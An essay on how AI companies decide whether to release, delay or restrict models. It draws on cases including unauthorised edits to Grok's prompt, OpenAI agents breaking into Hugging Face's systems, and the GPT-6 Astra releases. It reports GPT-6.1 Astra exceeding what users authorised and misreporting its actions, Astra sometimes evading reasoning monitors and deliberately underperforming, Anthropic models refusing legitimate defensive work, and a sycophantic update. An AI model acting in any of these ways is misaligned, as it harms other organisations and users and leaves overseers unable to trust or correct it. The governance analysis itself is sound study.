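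Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, so the evidence for what the rules allowed and who approved them is strong. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and said Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters didn't have a record of the discussion, so nobody outside Meta knows whether a reviewer objected to the passage, overlooked it, or assumed that a colleague had dealt with it.

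If four reviewers each had a 20 percent chance of missing a bad rule and judged independently, all four would miss it only once in 625 times. When all four approve a rule that most parents would reject immediately, they probably didn't judge it independently. They may all have skimmed the same part of a very long document. They may also have known what the chief executive wanted. Reuters, citing current and former employees, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made Meta's chatbots boring. Meta didn't comment on that claim.

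The approvals already amounted to unanimity, so Meta could not have used a stricter voting rule. Adding a fifth department would have done little if it had received the same document and instructions. Meta would have gained more by giving a child protection specialist only the section on children and asking for the three worst examples.

### Changes to Grok that one employee could make

xAI has published little about who approves changes to its chatbot, Grok, but it has described two cases in which an employee acted without approval. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation.

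In February 2025 users found that Grok's system prompt instructed it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that the company had reversed it. In May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt and bypassed its code review. It promised extra checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review.

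Both accounts come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an unnamed employee. If they are accurate, any one person could release a change to Grok alone in February, and that rule performs worst in mathematical models of committee error. Suppose 50 employees can edit the prompt and each has a 1 percent chance per year of making a harmful change. The chance of at least one harmful change per year is then 39 percent. If a second person must approve each edit and catches four out of five harmful ones, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

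The May incident shows the limit of that remedy, because the employee bypassed an existing review process. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a faulty update but did not identify who had approved it, so the episode is weak evidence about decision rules.

### Continuing the tests before the Hugging Face breach

The decision-makers are hardest to identify in the most serious case. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI staff had decided at least twice to let the tests continue or resume.

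On June 27 OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by agents to one of its evaluations, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its evaluations of hacking ability on July 7. The breach followed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that wants stricter oversight of OpenAI, compiled this sequence from the company's disclosures, including the quotation and dates.

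None of this shows who accepted the responders' advice in June or who approved the restart in July. It is also not known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee before the breach. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no publicly known dedicated staff, so it would have depended on the company to alert it.

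The responders may have judged sensibly given what they knew. An evaluation of hacking ability will produce some suspicious activity even when nothing is wrong, and one OpenAI employee admitted that similar incidents "have been happening for a while". People who see many harmless oddities learn to ignore them, as NASA's managers did with damaged O-rings.

By default, the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it, so on June 27 nobody had to argue that carrying on was safe. The restart on July 7 was a better opportunity to intervene, because the work had already stopped and someone had to act to resume it. OpenAI could have required a written explanation of the crash, approved by someone outside the evaluation team, before the restart.

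OpenAI's current 30-minute limit on unresolved alarms would reverse the default, but it might not have helped here. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that monitors its models' reasoning wasn't running on these evaluations, so it could not have raised an alarm. The responders had also found an explanation for the activity on June 27 and might have considered the matter resolved.

### Which cases a different vote would have changed

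The table sorts the cases by their main cause. It leaves out Altman's dismissal, where the directors had enough votes and lacked support elsewhere.

| Case | Main cause | Would another voting rule have changed the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India test, 2022 | Review bypassed | No, since nobody asked the safety board first |
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | No decision point for the directors | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Review nearly bypassed | No, Murati's check preserved the review |
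| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | No real decision point once the date was fixed | Possibly, if a tester had held a veto |
| Sycophantic update, 2025 | Advisers overruled, and no test for the fault | Probably, under unanimity |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reviewers shared a blind spot | No, all of them approved |
| Grok's prompt, February 2025 | No decision point | Yes, if a second person had to approve |
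| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Review bypassed | No |
| Hugging Face tests, 2026 | No known decision point outside the staff involved | Possibly, if any one person could stop the tests |

Only the sycophantic update clearly resembles the textbook problem, in which some members see a danger but are overruled. Thiokol's engineers were in the same position before the Challenger launch. In most of the other cases, any of the four rules would have produced the same result, because nobody called a vote or everyone who voted agreed.

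Voting rules may matter more than these cases suggest, because the cases became public through leaks, lawsuits, or failures that users could see. Companies rarely publish their votes, so if a panel quietly outvotes a worried member, the public is unlikely to find out unless something then goes wrong. Overruled objections are therefore probably more common than the table suggests. The cases also differ greatly in seriousness, so counting a flattering chatbot the same as a breach of another company's systems means little.

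A company with limited time for governance has a fairly clear order of priorities. It should first make sure that no model or major change can go out without a decision, then that the people deciding have independent evidence, and only then debate whether a release should need four votes or five.

### What resignations reveal

Safety staff who can't block a release can still resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Kokotajlo had left a month earlier because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. Nolan reported that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, called the global race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" after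 he left.

OpenAI replied in 2024 that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed rigorous debate, and gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would drop the agreements.

More people left in 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face breach. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but judged the risk from current models to be low. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to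 Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

OpenAI also dismissed people that autumn. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings showed the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate. A dismissal may also have causes that neither side can discuss publicly.

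Departures like these are weak evidence that a company has released something it should have held. A safety team of 100 people with an ordinary annual turnover of 15 percent would lose 15 people a year even if everyone approved of every release. People also leave because of pay, exhaustion or a better offer, and Campbell left OpenAI after it dissolved her team and she found no other job there that she wanted. It is harder to learn what employees who stay think, but Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most of OpenAI's employees seemed content.

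Giving up $1.7 million is good evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about risk. His claim about the India test was his most useful contribution because it concerned a specific event that Microsoft could check and eventually had to confirm. Outsiders can't investigate a general warning about culture in the same way.

Resignations also change the review panel. If the two most cautious of seven reviewers leave and the company replaces them with people keener to launch, the next vote may be unanimous without the model being any safer. A board could guard against this by asking departing safety staff itself which releases they would have stopped, and on what evidence.

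## AI releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models several times, which the public learned through Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, it delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review.

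### What Kolter's testimony leaves open

OpenAI has not disclosed when the two formal requests came or what prompted them. It also has not published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions under its agreements with the attorneys general.

The committee's voting rule could greatly affect which models it halts. The committee had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so it could split evenly. If each member independently recognises 80 percent of unsafe models and 80 percent of safe ones, a rule requiring three votes to halt a release would let through 18 percent of unsafe models and wrongly halt 2.7 percent of safe ones. Requiring only two votes would let through 2.7 percent of unsafe models and wrongly halt 18 percent of safe ones.

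Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that the committee normally examines important models before launch. If so, it is closer to a veto player than its formal powers imply. If staff wait until its questions are answered, it can delay a release by asking one. OpenAI does not allow its Safety Advisory Group this power.

Kolter also testified that the company's executives didn't push back. They may have complied because the committee could have halted the release anyway, which is how a strong veto usually works. Or they may have wanted the delay themselves, or thought it too short to contest. The testimony is consistent with all three explanations, but the committee deserves credit for the result only if the first is true.

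### Four weeks' delay for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has told the public much more about GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. On the night of August 6, the company concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, says a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

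OpenAI slowed down before it had established that Astra met either test. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to use the same burden of proof. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it would have had no reason to slow down until several weeks later.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, which described the delay as possibly the first case of a frontier developer slowing one of its own models because of hacking concerns.

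Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring software added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed. OpenAI required it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models and for all use of Astra with tools. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen a safeguard that needed less computing.

On August 28, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59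 percent for Sol.

Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether that is enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other filters that should catch many of those successes, so the real risk is lower, but tests can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

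OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to selected organisations and then to paying customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was in one respect harder to oversee than Sol. When testers told it to evade the software that monitors its reasoning, it sometimes could, including when it deliberately did badly in a test. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour outweighed this. If a release panel had made the decision, ten days of testing could not have resolved a member's objection to that judgement.

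Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model. OpenAI wrote that Astra's lack of failures in alignment tests did not establish that it was reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The caution is sensible, but the people deciding on the release needed it before September 3.

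### Who cleared Astra

OpenAI's posts of August 7, September 1 and September 3 use "we" throughout and don't identify who ordered or ended the pause. Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate. The posts don't mention the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter's testimony makes it likely that the committee reviewed Astra before launch, but it isn't public whether the committee asked for changes or how its members voted.

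No government could veto the release of GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that US officials had examined the model and not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that this was a weak assurance. The executive order behind the review lets developers offer agencies up to 30 days' access before a broad release, but it doesn't authorise agencies to require approval. The European Commission can evaluate models only once they are on the market.

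Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for designating Astra as Critical before adding safeguards for Critical models to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. Because it had not, staff had to devise the protections under pressure.

OpenAI set the standard, built the safeguards and judged whether they met the standard, all within a month and with a product waiting for release. It could also end the framework's halt on development by specifying those safeguards. If it had specified them a year earlier, staff who thought Astra fell short could have cited a requirement that wasn't written with Astra's launch in mind. Improvised safeguards can still be good, and OpenAI knew more about the danger in August 2026 than when it wrote the framework.

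The two-day gap between the Critical designation and the release also left outsiders almost no time to respond. A company could fix this by publishing its safeguards for a new danger level at least a few weeks before releasing the first model at that level.

### The upgrade that OpenAI withheld

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the GPT-6.1 Astra upgrade in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the upgrade had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

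These flaws make each other worse, because a user can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions and admits it, but may never find out if the agent gives a false account afterwards.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, via NPR, 2026) reported that researchers inside OpenAI raised the concern. Jain said the new model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI didn't say publicly whether the researchers' concern went through the Safety Advisory Group or whether anyone argued for release. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate again had the final decision.

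Unlike the testers who thought the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off, the researchers had measurements, which covered how well models stayed within their authorised scope. OpenAI had just used this behaviour to help justify releasing GPT-6 Astra, which did better at it than Sol, so the company would have found it awkward to release an upgrade that did worse. Comparing each model with the last one gives staff an objection that an executive can't easily dismiss as a feeling. But this works only if the last model was safe enough, and it doesn't help with a danger that no earlier model had.

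The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a delay, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the decision a cancellation. The label matters less than whether the next version has to pass the two tests that this one failed, because a company can cancel one version, continue training, and release the result under a new number.

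### Why holding it was easier than usual

OpenAI had several reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra besides its test results, and a new incident that week would have been very damaging. The company had paused training the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites. Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown. The day after the announcement, Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI with President Trump. In Congress, a bill introduced in July would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

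There were also commercial reasons to release it. Altman was scheduled to address the company's annual developer conference on the same day as the White House meeting, and a better model would have been an obvious announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August.

But OpenAI still had other new models to sell, so withholding the upgrade meant forgoing an improvement on a good model rather than a whole product. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the announcement. The day after the announcement, it added a section to Astra's safety report on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

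That should affect how many votes a panel requires. In the earlier example, a wrongful release was 40 times as bad as a wrongful hold costing $500 million, so a four-of-five rule was best. Suppose an upgrade is just as dangerous, but wrongly holding it costs only $25 million because customers keep using the previous version. A wrongful release is then 800 times as bad as a wrongful hold, and unanimity is best. A company could therefore sensibly require more agreement for a minor upgrade than for a new flagship model, although product teams probably expect the opposite.

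Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for a way to determine how such decisions are made, and for independent oversight so that they don't depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said OpenAI's information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the hold was right.

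### Restricting a model instead of holding it

In April 2026, Anthropic took its best-known precaution by releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make this kind of decision together, but there is no public account of which of them proposed the restriction or whether they disagreed.

Anthropic made the general release in June with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. Fable still went offline over a jailbreak soon after launch. Two months of restricted use had not exposed every problem, perhaps because carefully chosen partners have little reason to attack a model's safeguards.

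OpenAI did something similar with Astra, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two launches. OpenAI blocked Astra's most advanced hacking abilities in the versions for businesses and subscribers, and reserved them for a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI declined to name the other testers and that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to put those customers first.

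The US government sometimes asks for restrictions too. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model because of security concerns, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. A company that wants government contracts may treat such a request as a veto, even though it isn't one.

Restricting a model gives a divided panel something to agree on, but it also wrongly blocks some legitimate uses, as one unusually well-documented case shows. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused to help, apparently because its requests looked like hacking. Forlini wrote that Hugging Face told reporters it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead, which anyone could download.

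OpenAI expected the same problem with Astra and warned that its filters would sometimes block legitimate work. Such blocks are probably acceptable for a few weeks if defenders can quickly get an exemption. A panel that approves a restricted release should also decide who grants exemptions and how fast, because otherwise the restriction may do the most harm in an emergency.

### An indefinite delay for open weights

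OpenAI had also postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, in July 2025. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) described the delay as indefinite, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Altman announced the delay, and The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published the weights the following month.

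Altman used his discretion as chief executive to set a higher standard for published weights, though the published framework did not require it. A more impatient chief executive with the same powers could have released the model on schedule.

### Who stopped each release

The table gives the public information on each case. Where nobody has identified the person who decided, "Probable decider" means whoever had the authority under the company's written rule.

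| Case | Who raised the concern | Probable decider | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Not disclosed | Chief executive, who announced it | Delayed by weeks |
| Two OpenAI models, dates undisclosed | Safety and Security Committee | Committee, or executives at its request | Delayed, length unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not disclosed | Anthropic's two officers | Restricted to partners |
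| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Internal evaluators and experts | Chief executive or delegate | Delayed by weeks, then restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers | Chief executive or delegate | Not released as planned |

All these cases come from two companies, so they reveal little about developers such as Google DeepMind and Meta, whose published frameworks don't specify who can stop a release.

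None of these cases has a public record of a vote. Majority, consent and unanimity rules might all have given the same results, because a failed test or widespread internal concern can persuade nearly everyone. People raised concerns and executives sometimes acted on them, but these cases can't show which rule works best.

A comparison from August 2026 also suggests that the formal rule isn't the most important factor. OpenAI, where one executive decides, paused some of its work. Days earlier, Anthropic, which needs two officers to agree, had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If requiring more approvals were the main cause of caution, Anthropic would have been the more likely to pause. This single comparison is weak evidence, however, because OpenAI had just suffered the more serious incident and the two companies' models may have carried different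 risks.

### Holds that nobody announces

Companies usually decide whether to announce a hold. If two companies each hold five models in a year but only one announces them, that company will look far more careful even though both behaved the same way. The delays that Kolter described show that some holds go unannounced. OpenAI's public record would contain fewer of these delays without the lawsuit.

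The announced holds are probably not typical either. A company has a reason to publicise a hold when it is under pressure to look responsible, as OpenAI was in August and September 2026. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking also advertises its capability. A company has less reason to publicise a hold that exposes an embarrassing fault or reveals its plans to a competitor. GPT-6.1 Astra did have embarrassing faults, but The Wall Street Journal reported the decision first, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would otherwise have announced it.

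Companies can also misdescribe their reasons. They can say they delayed a model for safety when it was late because it performed poorly, or call a real safety problem a "technical issue". Even by OpenAI's own account, the Astra delay had mixed causes. A spokesperson told Forlini that the model was late partly because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and partly because the company then took extra time to make it safe.

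One way to judge an announced hold is by what the company gave up. Astra's delay is fairly good evidence of caution, since OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales of its best model and a good deal of computing power. The GPT-6.1 decision is somewhat weaker evidence because a close substitute was already on sale. Kolter's two delays can't be judged until somebody discloses how long they lasted.

Unlike a decision to hold a model back, a harmful release will probably attract attention whether or not the developer wants it to, for example when a chatbot threatens its users or an agent breaks into another company. The known failures and the known holds are therefore samples biased in different ways, and comparing their numbers would not show how often a company makes the right decision.

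### Do executives ever stop a release?

OpenAI delayed an open-weight model and a flagship model, and withheld an upgrade, under a rule that gives the final decision to its chief executive. Some critics of the single-executive rule are therefore wrong to suspect that a chief executive with a product to sell will never stop it.

A more modest criticism still holds, which is that executives stop a release only when stopping does their company little commercial harm or when releasing has become politically dangerous. The open-weight delay lasted weeks, Astra's lasted about a month, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a predecessor on the market. None of these decisions left OpenAI without a leading product for half a year while a competitor sold one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to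 verify a model's alignment internally.

Freedman also thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that without the August pause even more of its researchers would have left. If so, the staff had some of the informal power that veto-player theory predicts. The threat of leaving, which helped bring Altman back in 2023, may have pushed him towards caution in 2026. But this threat can't replace a safety rule, because it works only if researchers know about the problem and care enough to give up their jobs.

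A hold that the chief executive wanted shows that executive's judgement but almost nothing about the decision rule. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. Even if she is right, the next chief executive, or the same one in a worse financial position, could decide differently under the same framework.

Showing that a rule restrains executives requires cases in which the executive wanted to release a model and the rule prevented it. Kolter's two formal requests are the only known candidates, and even those are doubtful because they met no pushback. OpenAI could produce better evidence by having the chief executive record a provisional decision before the committee's final review. A year later, the committee could publish how many releases it delayed and how many of those the chief executive had been ready to approve.
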